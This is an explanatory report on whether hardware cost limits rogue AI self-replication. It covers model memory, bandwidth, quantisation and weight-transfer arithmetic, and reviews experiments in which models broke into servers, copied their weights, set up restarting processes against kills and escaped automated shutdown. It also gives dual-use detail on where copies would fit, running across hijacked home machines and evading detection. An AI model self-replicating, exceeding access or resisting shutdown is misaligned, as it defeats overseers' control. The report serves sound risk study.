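# Inference hardware cost as a limit on rogue AI copies

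## The objection and its premises

Rogue replication is an AI safety scenario in which an AI system obtains computers, starts copies of itself on them and keeps the copies running without anyone's permission. The hardware objection is that capable AI models run only on scarce, expensive chips, so copies outside human control would be few and would soon run out of money or machines. Someone who holds this view may accept that a model can break into a server and start a second copy there, but still expect the number of copies to stay small.

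The objection responds to a fear described in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter on the dangers of AI. Grey and Segerie argue that once a system can copy itself reliably, monitoring its network calls or shutting down servers no longer works, and copies could spread across global infrastructure, hide there and resist removal. They add that the copies would evolve, with those that make money more efficiently or evade detection better displacing the rest. Both claims assume a large and growing population of copies. Selection needs many copies that differ from one another, and someone could stop a system that runs on four rented machines by switching off just those four.

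### Models, copies and hardware

A language model is a program that reads and writes text. Nearly everything it has learned is stored in its weights, which are numbers that training produces and that a computer must load into memory to run the model. 500 billion weights at two bytes each take up a terabyte. An open-weight model, such as the Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba, has weights that anyone may download. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their leading models but keep the weights on servers they control.

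Inference means running a trained model to produce output. The model writes its output one token at a time, a token being a unit of text that is on average somewhat shorter than an English word. Each token takes arithmetic on billions of weights. Ordinary processors do this slowly, so most operators use accelerators, chips built for the parallel arithmetic of AI models. Data centres commonly use Nvidia's A100 and H100, graphics processing units (GPUs) that usually have 80 gigabytes of memory each.

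A rogue instance is a running copy of an AI model that no person has authorised or controls. A model by itself only produces text. To act on the world, it needs a harness, which is software that passes the model's output to tools such as a command line and returns the results to the model.

A weight-based copy holds its own weights and runs them on hardware it has obtained. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research group Palisade, lists three parts of a full copy: the weights, the harness and the inference runtime, which is the program that loads the weights and answers requests. The largest model that copied itself in the paper's experiments had about 119 gigabytes of weights. The receiving machine needs enough disk space to store those weights and enough accelerator memory to run them.

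An API-based copy is an agent program that buys or steals inference through the interface (API) that a provider sells to ordinary customers, so it holds no model weights itself. *Personality self-replicators*, an essay posted on the AI Alignment Forum in early 2026, illustrates how small such a copy can be with OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework in which a few text files, about 50 kilobytes in total, distinguish one agent from another. In the essay's harmless scenario, an owner tells her agent to copy itself and goes to bed. The agent uses her account with a hosting company to create a small server, installs OpenClaw there, copies its files across and starts the second instance. The upload takes about a second, and a free hosting plan may be enough because the model runs on the provider's hardware. The essay credits RepliBench, a set of tests that the UK AI Security Institute published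 in 2025, with the earliest description of this route.

An API-based copy still relies on accelerators, but the provider owns them and the copy pays for their use by the token. The copy also depends on companies that can close its account, delete its server or block its payments. A weight-based copy must instead find, occupy and conceal its hardware. The boundary between the two can shift over time. In a comment under *Personality self-replicators*, its author expected early replicators of the kind the essay describes to call the leading commercial models, and later ones to run their own models as open models improve.

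An agent built on a closed model cannot choose freely between the two forms, because the API gives it no access to its own weights. To make a weight-based copy of itself, it would first have to steal its weights from the developer. Otherwise it can only install a different model as its successor. Air and colleagues therefore had the Claude and GPT agents they tested install the weights of a Qwen model on the target machine.

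### The argument in five steps

Stated in full, the objection runs as follows.

1. A model able to sustain itself (to find machines, pay for them or break into them, and repair what goes wrong) is large.
2. Large models need hardware that is scarce and that people watch.
3. That hardware costs more per hour than a copy can earn or steal.
4. Copies would therefore be few.
5. Being few, they could do little.

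Specialists usually assert only part of this chain. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* collected outside reactions to Palisade's experiment, in which language models hacked test servers and installed working copies on them. Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, said that for a model as strong as Mythos, then Anthropic's most powerful, self-replication is "not currently feasible, due to the intense resource requirements involved". The security experts in the article named scale as the biggest practical problem, because moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would probably generate a lot of suspicious traffic. Antoine Casanova-Mazet, who heads innovation at HIM Business School, called the result "a worm with a planner attached". A worm is malicious software that spreads from machine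 to machine by itself.

These statements support the first two premises, about size and about scarce, watched hardware, but only within limits. Watkins was speaking of a Mythos-class model and of the present. He ranked self-replication below ransomware and credential theft "for now", and took the experiment as a warning about where things are heading. Casanova-Mazet thought the rate of improvement was what was new in the study. Neither man gave a figure for what a copy costs or could earn, so their statements don't support premise 3, on which the word "few" largely depends.

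Air and colleagues similarly concede in Palisade's own paper that a rogue frontier system would face barriers that a human attacker spreading a small open model would not. The system would have to steal or recreate its weights, and they note that the most capable models may need specialised infrastructure and substantially more hardware.

The objection had become narrower by October 2026. Anthropic had by then published experiments on what it calls weight-based replicators, and the main reservation in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* was that the models that could reliably complete the replication sequence were too big for inexpensive devices, while the models that fitted on such devices were not yet reliable. This leaves a gap between a capability floor (the least capable model that could keep itself running and spread without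 help) and a memory ceiling (the largest model that a given class of device can hold). Because the memory ceiling depends on the device, premise 1 can be true for a television box but false for a workstation.

Other specialists accept that the gap will close but have doubts about the timing or the effects. In Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Chris Canal, chief executive of the model-testing company EquiStamp, said he would have put the time for real worry at about the summer of 2027, a little later than Anthropic does. Michael Bailey, who studies botnets (networks of hijacked devices) at Georgia Tech, expects self-replicating models to appear, but thinks they will mostly change the economics between attackers and defenders rather than do anything new. His objection does not depend on the cost of accelerators.

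### Where the steps can come apart

Premise 2 combines two claims, that suitable hardware is scarce and that somebody monitors it. Air and colleagues give the scarcity claim some support. They say few internet-facing servers have suitable GPUs, and they think finding one that is both reachable and exploitable is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory. They are more doubtful about monitoring. A replicating agent leaves traces, including large file transfers, unusual GPU activity and new inference processes, but all of these are routine at a company that works with AI models. Detection is therefore likely to be weakest on the servers best suited to hosting a copy, and the suspicious traffic that the Live Science experts had in mind would stand out more in an office network than in a machine-learning cluster.

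Premise 3 compares what a copy's hardware costs per hour, *c*, with what the copy brings in per hour, *g*, in money or in the value of stolen machine time. If *g* is smaller than *c*, a copy with savings *S* lasts *S*/(*c* − *g*) hours. If *g* is larger, the surplus can pay for a second copy, and the population can grow. Air and colleagues put the rent of two H100s, enough for the larger of their Qwen models, at $5 to $8 an hour, so a copy on rented machines would have to bring in $120 to $192 a day to break even. A copy that earns less could still run for months. With $10,000 in savings, costs of $6 an hour and income of $4, it would last 5,000 hours, or about seven months. Whether a copy would "soon run out of money" therefore depends on its starting balance as well as on the price of chips.

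The step to premise 4 assumes that nobody helps the copies. A criminal group or a state could pay for the machines, and *Personality self-replicators* mentions people who might assist an agent for money, out of misguided ideology or because the agent persuaded them. Hardware cost is therefore much less of a limit on copies that a wealthy sponsor launches and then loses control of than on copies with no sponsor.

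Premise 5 is the weakest, since a small number of copies could direct a large number of machines. Bailey thinks a realistic AI botnet would resemble a dropper, malware that gets onto a device and then installs other code. Each infected machine would hold a small coordinating tool that takes instructions from elsewhere in the network, and only some machines would need to run a model. Infected devices don't need powerful hardware to do damage. The Mirai botnet consisted of routers, cameras and similar household equipment, and in 2016 an attack using it made Amazon, PayPal and other large sites unreachable for many users. Mirai shows that a count of running models can understate how many computers those models direct, though it isn't an example of a few machines doing great harm, because it relied on a large number of devices.

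### Absolute, economic and relative versions

People who cite hardware cost do not all mean the same thing by it, and evidence against one meaning can leave another untouched.

The absolute version of the objection is that copies cannot run at all outside data centres. This is a claim about memory and chips, not money. A single model above the capability floor, running at a usable speed on a home or office computer, would refute it. Watkins's remark comes closest to this version, though he limited it to the strongest models and to the present.

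The economic version of the objection is that rogue copies can run, but only at a loss. Refuting it would require a copy that earns more than it costs to run, and keeps doing so after the owners of the machines, the banks and the hosting companies begin to react. Fitting a capable model onto a gaming computer would not be enough. Because this version depends heavily on prices, it is the one most likely to be true in one year and false a few years later.

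In the relative version of the objection, rogue copies may run and even earn enough to cover their costs, but better-funded systems are more capable. Firms and governments can afford larger models and more of them, so rogue copies would tend to lose out when competing for paid work and machines. Cheaper inference does little to weaken this version, because everyone else also pays the lower price.

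If a sufficiently capable model fits on a gaming computer, the absolute version of the objection is false. The economic version still holds if the copy earns fifty cents a day from odd jobs while the machine costs two dollars a day. If the copy turns to fraud and covers its costs, the economic version fails too, but the copy may still be far weaker than the systems its targets can buy to protect themselves, and then the relative version holds. The relative version can also fail while the economic version holds. A stolen copy of a leading company's newest model would match any rival in skill, at least for some months, but might still go bankrupt within weeks because it needs a rack of accelerators.

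The versions also differ in how much harm they would leave possible. If the absolute version were true, defenders could confine their search to data centres. The relative version would not justify that limit, because something can be outclassed and still be hard to get rid of. *Personality self-replicators* cites the malware Emotet as an example. In 2021, agencies from eight countries jointly seized servers and made arrests, but Emotet was spreading again within a year, even though its operators presumably had less money than eight governments. However, those operators were people who could rebuild what the police had taken down, whereas a rogue instance would have to do that work itself.

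The general reply to the objection is that running a model of a given ability gets cheaper over time, so a price that limits the number of copies today may not do so later. Copies could also steal computing power that other people have paid for, and the rental price of an accelerator would then no longer limit their number.

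## What one running copy needs: memory, bandwidth and shared use

Whether a computer can run a weight-based copy depends largely on its memory and memory bandwidth. The amount of memory its chip can use sets the largest model it can hold. Memory bandwidth, the number of bytes the chip can read from that memory each second, limits how fast a single copy can write. Short calculations give both limits and show how much hardware premises 1 and 2 of the objection rule out.

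### Memory for the weights and for the text in use

A model's size usually means its number of parameters, or weights. *N* parameters stored at *b* bits each take up *N* × *b* / 8 bytes. Developers usually release weights at 16 bits, or two bytes, so a model with 9 billion parameters should need about 18 gigabytes (GB). Qwen3.5-9B, from Alibaba's Qwen team, is a 19.3 GB download, which implies that it has roughly 9.6 billion parameters.

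The same formula can be used to work out the number of bits per parameter from the size of the weights. Palisade's largest self-copying model had 122 billion parameters and 119 GB of weights, or about 8 bits per parameter. At 16 bits, the weights would have needed 244 GB, more than the 160 GB of memory on the two H100s that ran it.

A running model also needs working memory. To write each token, it refers back to the text in use, which for an agent includes its instructions, the commands it has issued and their output. The inference program saves some intermediate numbers for every token of that text in a key-value cache, so that it doesn't have to compute them again. In a standard design, each token adds 2 × *L* × *H* × *D* numbers to the cache, where *L* is the number of layers (processing stages) that keep a cache, *H* is the number of key-value heads in each layer and *D* is the length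 of each list that a head stores. The formula includes a 2 because each head stores two lists per token, a key and a value.

According to Qwen, the 9B model has 32 layers, and 8 of them use attention with a cache that grows with the text. Each of those 8 has 4 key-value heads of length 256, so the cache stores 16,384 numbers per token, or about 33 kilobytes at 16 bits. A text of 100,000 tokens adds 3.3 GB, and the standard maximum of 262,144 tokens adds 8.6 GB, almost half the size of the 16-bit weights. If all 32 layers kept a growing cache, it would be four times as large.

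GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, is much bigger but compresses its cache. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis reproduces the model's configuration in *GLM-5.2*. It implies that the cache stores 576 numbers per token in each of 78 layers, or about 90 kilobytes per token. At the model's maximum text length of about a million tokens, the cache would occupy 94 GB.

An agent's text is normally long because every command adds to it. Air and colleagues report that exceeding the maximum text length was a typical reason for failure in runs that had already started a replication sub-agent.

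### Quantisation and its cost in quality

Quantisation means storing weights with fewer bits each. At 4 bits, a program rounds every weight to one of 16 values and keeps a scaling factor for each small block of weights so that the 16 values cover the right range. Going from 16 bits to 4 saves nearly three quarters of the memory. For the 26B model in Gemma 4, an open-weight family, Google estimates 57.7 GB at 16 bits, 28.8 GB at 8 bits and 14.4 GB at 4 bits. These estimates include a 20% allowance for loading but exclude the cache. LM Studio, a desktop program that runs models on home computers, lists 17 GB as the minimum system memory for this model (*gemma-4-26b-a4b*).

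Models appear to lose little quality at 4 bits. NVIDIA (2026) compared the same 26B model at 16 bits with a version whose largest components it had converted to its own 4-bit format. Scores fell by 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points on four tests: graduate-level science questions, general knowledge, programming and following instructions. They rose by about one point on a mathematics competition and by 0.3 points on another test of following instructions. Rounding the weights is unlikely to have improved the model's mathematics, so a one-point difference is probably noise, and the losses are smaller than that.

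However, NVIDIA sells chips designed for this format, and all six tests consist of separate short tasks. A rogue instance would have to take hundreds of steps in a row, so small losses in accuracy would compound. If quantisation lowered the success rate of each step from 99.5% to 99.3%, the chance of completing 200 steps without an error would fall from 37% to 25%. The drop would matter less for an agent that notices and repairs its mistakes.

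Developers can also use quantisation-aware training, which simulates the lower precision during training so that the model learns to compensate for it. Google publishes 4-bit versions of Gemma 4 made this way and says they perform almost identically to the originals, whereas quantisation after training can degrade quality. For phones, Google stores some layers of its two smallest models at 2 bits.

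### The speed limit for a single copy

Each token depends on the one before, so for every token the chip must read all the weights that the calculation uses. This gives an upper limit on speed:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / bytes read per token.

A dense model uses all its weights to generate each token. With 27 billion parameters at 4 bits each, the weights take up 13.5 GB, so a chip that reads 1,000 GB a second from memory can generate at most 74 tokens a second for one copy, however fast its arithmetic is.

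A mixture-of-experts model reads only a small fraction of its weights for each token. Most of its weights sit in blocks called experts, and in each layer a small routing component selects a few experts for each token. GLM-5.2 has 256 selectable experts in most of its layers and uses 8 of them per token, plus one that is always active. *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, Z.ai's download page for the model, lists 744 billion total parameters and 40 billion active ones, meaning those used for each token. (SemiAnalysis counts 753 billion in the released files, a difference of about 1%.) Google DeepMind gives 25.2 billion total and 3.8 billion active parameters for the 26B Gemma model, whose full name, Gemma 4 26B A4B, refers to both figures.

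All the experts still have to be in memory, because the selection changes from token to token. A mixture-of-experts model therefore needs as much memory as a dense model of its total size, but a lone copy runs at about the speed of a dense model of its active size. This helps a copy on a machine with plenty of slow memory. For instance, a desktop computer with no accelerator, whose ordinary memory supplied 80 GB a second, could generate up to 42 tokens a second with the 4-bit Gemma model.

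Many systems use speculative decoding to produce more than one token per reading of the weights. A small add-on drafts several tokens, and the main model checks them together. SemiAnalysis cites Z.ai's figure of up to 5.47 accepted tokens per check for GLM-5.2. For a dense model, five accepted tokens per check would raise the speed ceiling almost fivefold. A mixture-of-experts model gains less when it serves one copy, since the drafted tokens may need different experts, which requires the chip to read more weights per check.

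The formula applies only to writing new text. A model can process existing text many tokens at a time, so its speed there is limited by arithmetic rather than bandwidth. At about two operations per active parameter per token, GLM-5.2 needs 8 × 10¹⁵ operations to process 100,000 tokens. A chip that managed 100 trillion useful operations a second would take 80 seconds to do this before the copy could start writing.

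### Which models fit on which machines

NVIDIA's *DGX B200 datasheet* (2026) describes a server with eight accelerators that together have 1,440 GB of memory and 64 terabytes (TB) a second of memory bandwidth. The top gaming card has 32 GB, according to NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5090*, and TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 Founders Edition* lists its bandwidth as 1.79 TB a second. The unified-memory computer, in which the processor and graphics chip share one pool of memory, is the Mac Studio with the M5 Ultra chip. Apple (2026) lists it with up to 512 GB of memory and 1.2 TB a second of bandwidth. The 512 GB version is due in late October 2026, but the previous generation already offered that capacity with about a third less bandwidth.

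With every model at 4 bits and a single copy running, the ceilings in tokens per second are:

| Model | Weights | Read per token | Eight-accelerator server | RTX 5090 | Mac Studio, 512 GB | 4 GB device |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (744B, 40B active) | 372 GB | 20 GB | 3,200 | does not fit | 60 | does not fit |
| Dense 27B model | 13.5 GB | 13.5 GB | 4,700 | 130 | 89 | does not fit |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B (3.8B active) | 12.6 GB | 1.9 GB | 34,000 | 940 | 630 | does not fit |
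| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.5 GB | 4.5 GB | 14,000 | 400 | 270 | does not fit |

Real speeds are lower. The server column assumes that all eight accelerators share the reading perfectly, which is unrealistic for small models. One accelerator could hold any of the three smaller models, but its limit would be one eighth as high. Reading the cache also takes time, so with 100,000 tokens of text in use, the limit for Qwen3.5-9B on the gaming card drops from 400 to about 230.

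The most important entry for the objection is GLM-5.2 on the Mac Studio. The computer could generate at most 60 tokens a second, or about 5 million a day, from a model that needs a data-centre server in its official 8-bit form. If GLM-5.2 is above the capability floor, the absolute version of the objection is false, because one desktop computer can run a copy. The same figures apply to GLM-5.3, a later release that uses the same base model.

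The precision of GLM-5.2's weights affects which servers can hold them. At 8 bits, the weights take up 744 GB. Eight H100s have only 640 GB in total, while eight H200s, the next version of that chip, have 1.1 TB, according to the reseller SabrePC's page *NVIDIA HGX Solutions*. At 16 bits, the weights need 1,488 GB, slightly more than the B200 server has, though NVIDIA's newer B300 server has 2.1 TB.

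The gaming card can hold the dense 27B model's weights at 8 bits, leaving 5 GB for the cache, or at 4 bits, leaving 18.5 GB. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware and models, lists Gemma 3 27B among the models that run on a single card of this type.

None of the four models fits on the 4 GB device. Even at 3 bits, Qwen3.5-9B would need about 3.4 GB, which leaves too little for the operating system and the cache. Google's table lists only one Gemma 4 model that needs less than 4 GB at 4 bits, the small E2B at 2.9 GB. A special phone version of E2B needs 1.1 GB.

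### Shared use and the number of instances

A single copy uses an accelerator inefficiently, because the chip reads billions of weights to produce one token. Batching spreads that reading over many requests. The server collects the requests that are waiting, reads the weights once and advances each request by one token. For a dense model with *W* bytes of weights, *K* bytes of cache per request and a bandwidth of *B*, a batch of *n* requests produces at most

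*n* × *B* / (*W* + *n* × *K*)

tokens per second, as long as the chip's arithmetic keeps up. Take Qwen3.5-9B at 4 bits on the RTX 5090, with 20,000 tokens of text per request. One request gets about 350 tokens a second. Twenty requests together get about 2,000, or 100 each, and occupy less than 18 GB of the card's 32. The cost per token falls by a factor of almost six, and the growing share of time spent on reading caches is what prevents it from falling further.

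Mixture-of-experts models need larger batches to benefit as much from batching, because different requests use different experts. If each request used 8 of the 256 experts in a GLM-5.2 layer at random, 100 requests would together use about 96% of them (1 − (1 − 8/256)¹⁰⁰), so the server would read almost the whole model at each step. On the B200 server, this allows up to 18,000 tokens a second in total, five to six times the rate for one request. With 1,000 requests, the limit would be around 170,000, but the cache would hold only about 12,000 tokens per request.

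Unlike a lone copy, a commercial provider can fill such batches with its customers' requests. *Gemma 4 26B A4B*, a page on the price-tracking site CloudPrice, lists the model on Amazon's cloud at $0.40 per million tokens written. Air and colleagues put the rent of one A100, which can hold this model even at 16 bits, at $1 to $2 an hour. A lone copy that wrote 100 tokens a second for half of each hour would produce 180,000 tokens an hour. Even at $1 an hour, those tokens would cost about $5.60 per million, 14 times Amazon's price.

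The shared service has a smaller advantage for agents that send much more text than they write, because Amazon also charges $0.13 per million input tokens. An agent that sends 50,000 tokens of accumulated text for every 500 it writes would pay $13 in input charges per million tokens written, unless it got a discount for repeated text. A copy with its own machine keeps the earlier text in its cache and doesn't have to process it again.

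Batching also lets one server run many instances. After loading GLM-5.2 at 4 bits, the B200 server has more than 1,000 GB left, enough for 100 separate agents with 100,000 tokens of text each. The time spent reading weights would limit each agent to about 180 tokens a second. The agents' tools could run on cheap servers elsewhere, where small programs would send text to the rogue server and carry out its replies, much as API-based copies do with a commercial provider.

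A shortage of servers alone therefore doesn't imply premise 4, that copies would be few. But copies that share servers are easier to stop, because switching off one machine would end all 100 instances. Estimates of how much work rogue copies could do should use the number of instances, and estimates of how hard they would be to remove should use the number of machines.

Estimates of total computing power often use a different unit, the H100-equivalent, which is the number of H100 accelerators that would supply the same computing power, usually measured by arithmetic speed. Converting H100-equivalents into a number of instances requires specifying the model, the precision and the degree of sharing. The unit can also mislead about single machines. A 512 GB Mac Studio is equivalent to more than six H100s by memory, but it reads that memory more slowly than one gaming card does.

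### Splitting a model across machines

A model too large for one machine can run on several. One method splits every layer across the chips, so they all work on the same token at once. The chips must then combine their results, normally twice per layer, or 156 times per token for GLM-5.2. This works inside a server because the connections between chips are fast. NVIDIA lists 1.8 TB a second between chips in its eight-chip systems.

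Apple's Mac Studios can also work together over cables that carry up to 120 gigabits (15 GB) a second, less than a hundredth of NVIDIA's figure. By Apple's own measurement, four linked machines run inference up to three times as fast as one. Together they could hold about 2 TB in memory, enough for GLM-5.2 at 16 bits. But that speed depends on the machines being next to each other. Over the internet, assuming a delay of 20 milliseconds per exchange, the 156 exchanges needed for each token would take about three seconds.

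The other method gives each machine a block of consecutive layers. Each machine runs its layers and passes an intermediate result to the next. For GLM-5.2 that result is 6,144 numbers, or about 12 kilobytes, which an ordinary 100-megabit connection transmits in a millisecond. The obstacle is network delay rather than the amount of data.

At 4 bits, GLM-5.2 would need at least twelve RTX 5090s. If each card were in a different home, each token would require twelve network trips of 20 milliseconds, plus 11 milliseconds to read the weights, which would limit a single copy to about four tokens a second. In one building, with a delay of 0.2 milliseconds per trip, the same cards could reach about 70 tokens a second. Speculative decoding helps the scattered group because one pass through all the machines can confirm several tokens. Running many instances at once also helps, because each machine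 can work on one instance's token while another's is in transit.

A chain of hijacked home computers could thus support several slow instances of a large model more easily than a single fast one. The chain would also be fragile. If each of the twelve owners independently left their computer on 90% of the time, all twelve would be available only 28% of the time, so the chain would need spare machines that held the same layers.

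### Moving the weights

A copy that spreads by carrying its own weights must send them to each new machine. The transfer time in seconds is the size of the weights in bytes times 8, divided by the connection speed in bits per second. A slow home connection may upload at 20 megabits per second, while many servers have connections of a gigabit per second or more.

| Weights | 20 megabits/s | 100 megabits/s | 1 gigabit/s |
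|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 at 8 bits (744 GB) | 3.4 days | 16.5 hours | 1.7 hours |
| Palisade's largest model (119 GB) | 13 hours | 2.6 hours | 16 minutes |
| Dense 27B model at 4 bits (13.5 GB) | 1.5 hours | 18 minutes | 1.8 minutes |
| Qwen3.5-9B at 4 bits (4.5 GB) | 30 minutes | 6 minutes | 36 seconds |

Air and colleagues report 30 to 60 minutes for each replication, but most of their runs were between two containers on the same server, so these times are weak evidence of how long replication takes over real networks. In one experiment over the internet, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India. The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each, including the break-in. If the weights were in 16-bit form (54 GB), an average of 133 megabits a second would have been enough to move them in that time. Transfers sometimes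 failed, and timeouts were a common cause of unsuccessful runs.

For an open-weight model, the sender's connection may not matter. In some of Palisade's runs the agent, without being prompted, had the target download the weights from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. A stolen closed model has no such public source unless somebody publishes it.

A copy could send its weights slowly to avoid attention. At 10 megabits a second, the 27B model would arrive within three hours, but GLM-5.2 would take almost a week. Even so, transfer time does little to limit the number of copies. If every copy of GLM-5.2 made another every 16.5 hours, the population would grow about a thousandfold in a week, provided there was a machine able to hold each new copy.

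## How capable a model must be to keep itself running

Premise 1 of the hardware objection is that a model able to sustain itself must be large. Testing this premise requires estimating the capability floor, which is the lowest level of capability at which a model could sustain itself without help, and then estimating how much memory a model at that level needs. Nobody has measured the floor directly, because that would require releasing a rogue instance. Researchers have instead tested some of the tasks involved in closed environments.

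Keeping a model running involves three tasks. Copying means starting another instance on a machine the model can already use. Acquiring means renting or breaking into a new machine. Sustaining means staying funded and undisturbed for months while software breaks, bills fall due and people try to shut the copies down. A rogue instance with no helpers has to do all three, so it must be capable enough for the hardest one, and the ability to copy itself is not enough.

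### Copying onto a supplied machine

Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai tested only whether models could copy themselves (*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, 2025). They gave 32 open-weight models, from 1.7 to 123 billion parameters, the same harness and ten attempts each. In the prompt, they told each model to start a running copy of itself in a second container (an isolated environment that behaves like a separate computer) and supplied the credentials for getting one. The container had an A800, a data-centre GPU with 80 GB of memory.

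The model had to plan the remaining steps itself, and the researchers had deliberately left some necessary packages off the software list. An attempt succeeded if the model server and the agent program both ran in the new container and answered requests. The time limit was two hours for models above 30 billion parameters and 40 minutes for smaller ones.

Eleven of the 32 models tested copied themselves at least once. Mistral-Large-2411, with 123 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5-32B each succeeded in seven of ten attempts, and Qwen2.5-14B succeeded in three. (The paper's introduction gives a rate of 10% for a model of 14 billion parameters, which may refer to Phi-4, the other model of about that size in the test.) With only ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 11% to 60%. Still, a small model can sometimes copy itself. At 4 bits per parameter, the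 weights of Qwen2.5-14B would take up 7.4 GB, which fits on an ordinary gaming card.

The Mistral result is also mild evidence against the worry that small rounding errors from quantisation ruin long tasks, because a heavily quantised model seems to have tied for the best score on a task with dozens of steps. At 16 bits, the model's 123 billion parameters need 246 GB, three times what the A800 holds. At 4 bits they would need about 62 GB, and a script name in the published command log includes "gptq", the name of a common quantisation method.

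Pan and colleagues found that a model's success rate correlated at 0.69 with its average score on LiveBench, a public test of general ability, and that no model scoring below about 39 succeeded. If the threshold depends on ability, it doesn't correspond to a fixed model size in gigabytes, because developers keep making models of the same size more capable.

In further trials, Qwen2.5-72B coped with missing software, occupied network ports and a disk that was too small, in one case by deleting existing files. When told to keep its process from being killed, it set up a background program that restarted the process whenever someone stopped it. That would help after a crash, but not against an owner who turns off the machine. Pan and colleagues say they provided the computing resources themselves, and they treat how a model might acquire resources as a separate question.

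### Testing the components separately

RepliBench, a set of tests from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), splits replication into four components: obtaining weights, obtaining computing power, replicating onto it and persisting there. Its 20 tasks include passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing power from a cloud provider. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of these tasks, and by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60%.

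The models were better at obtaining computing power and money than at installing themselves and keeping access, which suggests that acquiring a machine may be easier than copying onto it. But the tasks were simplified, and a bank's fraud checks are probably harder to simulate than a software installation. AISI considers current models unlikely to succeed in the real world, where they would have to complete several actions in sequence undetected.

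Scoring each stage separately also overstates what a model can do from start to finish. If a model had a 60% chance at each of four stages and no retries, it would complete all four 13% of the time. Scores that allow many tries overstate this ability further. Air and colleagues note that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of RepliBench's 20 task families when one success in ten tries counted as a pass. A model that succeeded on 7% of individual tries would reach that 50% mark.

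### Breaking in and copying in one run

In the Palisade study of May 2026, Air and colleagues tested acquiring and copying together. In the main experiment, an agent in one container had to break into a web server in another, find login details there, transfer a model's weights and start the model. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests.

| Model running the agent | Weights it copied | GPUs for the copied model | Working copies |
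|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | two H100s | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | two H100s | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | two H100s | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | two H100s | 0 of 47 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | its own | one A100 | 16 of 48 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | its own | two H100s | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | its own | one A100 | 4 of 31 (13%) |
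| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | its own | one A100 | 0 of 25 |

These figures exclude runs in which the model refused the task, which makes sense for measuring what a model can do when it tries. Some models refused often. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused in 77 of 124 runs and, counting refusals, produced a working copy in only 7% of attempts.

The improvement from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6, over nine months, came entirely from the steps after taking control of the server. Opus 4 took full control in all 36 runs but transferred the weights in only 8 and got a working copy in 2. Opus 4.6 took control in 35 runs and transferred the weights in all of those. For the Claude models, the hard part was setting up a large model on an unfamiliar machine, which agrees with the RepliBench results.

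Qwen3.6-27B gained control of the server in only 28 of 48 runs, but it transferred the weights in 27 of those and started a working copy in 16. The larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B gained control slightly more often, in 30 of 47 runs, but most of those runs failed at the handover to the second agent, which was supposed to do the copying.

Air and colleagues also started new runs from finished copies of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. The second generation succeeded in 9% of runs and the third in 6%. The weights were unchanged, so the lower rates may come from the different target servers or flaws in how the previous agent had set up the machine.

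### Conditions that made the task easier

The researchers prompted the agent to break in and replicate, and they named the server to attack. Even in the run that crossed four countries, they had already stored the next server's address on each machine. Each server had one planted weakness and lacked the firewalls, rate limits and intrusion detection that a company would normally use. The servers also stored login details where real web applications rarely keep them.

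Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, told The Guardian that such test environments are "like soft jelly in many cases", according to Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*. He thought the research was valuable but expected far less alarming results in a company network with even a medium level of monitoring.

The most important condition for the hardware objection is that every target already had GPUs with enough memory for the model. Weak defences and a named target make up for a lack of skill, so a more skilled model might not need them, but skill can't add memory to a server that has no accelerator. Both research groups supplied suitable machines, so they did not test premise 2, that large models need scarce and watched hardware. Their experiments measured how well a model can use such a machine once it has found one, but not how often it would find one.

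Qwen3.6-27B needed three runs on average for each working copy. If only one in a thousand equally vulnerable servers had a suitable GPU, it would need about three thousand runs per copy and would leave traces on many servers it couldn't use. An agent that could tell from outside which servers had GPUs would need far fewer runs.

Palisade's public simulator, built from its measured times and success rates, rests on the same assumption. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that in the simulator Opus produced 13,000 copies within twelve hours, given an unlimited supply of targets. If each copy ran on two H100s, as in the experiment, the copies would occupy 26,000 H100s. The researchers call the number of copies an upper limit. The hardware objection is that nothing like that supply of targets exists.

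### Staying online under pressure

Experiments on persistence are rarer, and they last hours at most. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) at Shanghai AI Laboratory came closest to testing whether a model can keep itself running. They ran agents as a service on a cluster of computers while an automatic process kept removing their instances. The prompt asked each agent to keep its service available. Adding instances to the existing service helped only briefly, because the process removed those too. The agent had to notice this and set up a separate service that the process didn't touch.

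Of 21 model variants, 18 started new instances at least once, but only seven ever escaped the shutdowns. Claude 3.7 Sonnet escaped in 70% of runs, DeepSeek-V3 in 50% and Claude Sonnet 4 in 40%. Qwen2.5-72B started new instances in 80% of runs but never escaped. In one log, it repeats the same command while the number of instances keeps falling. Size alone was evidently a poor predictor of escape, since Llama-3.1-405B, far larger than any model in the Fudan study, never escaped, whereas Qwen3-32B did so in 10% of runs with its reasoning mode off.

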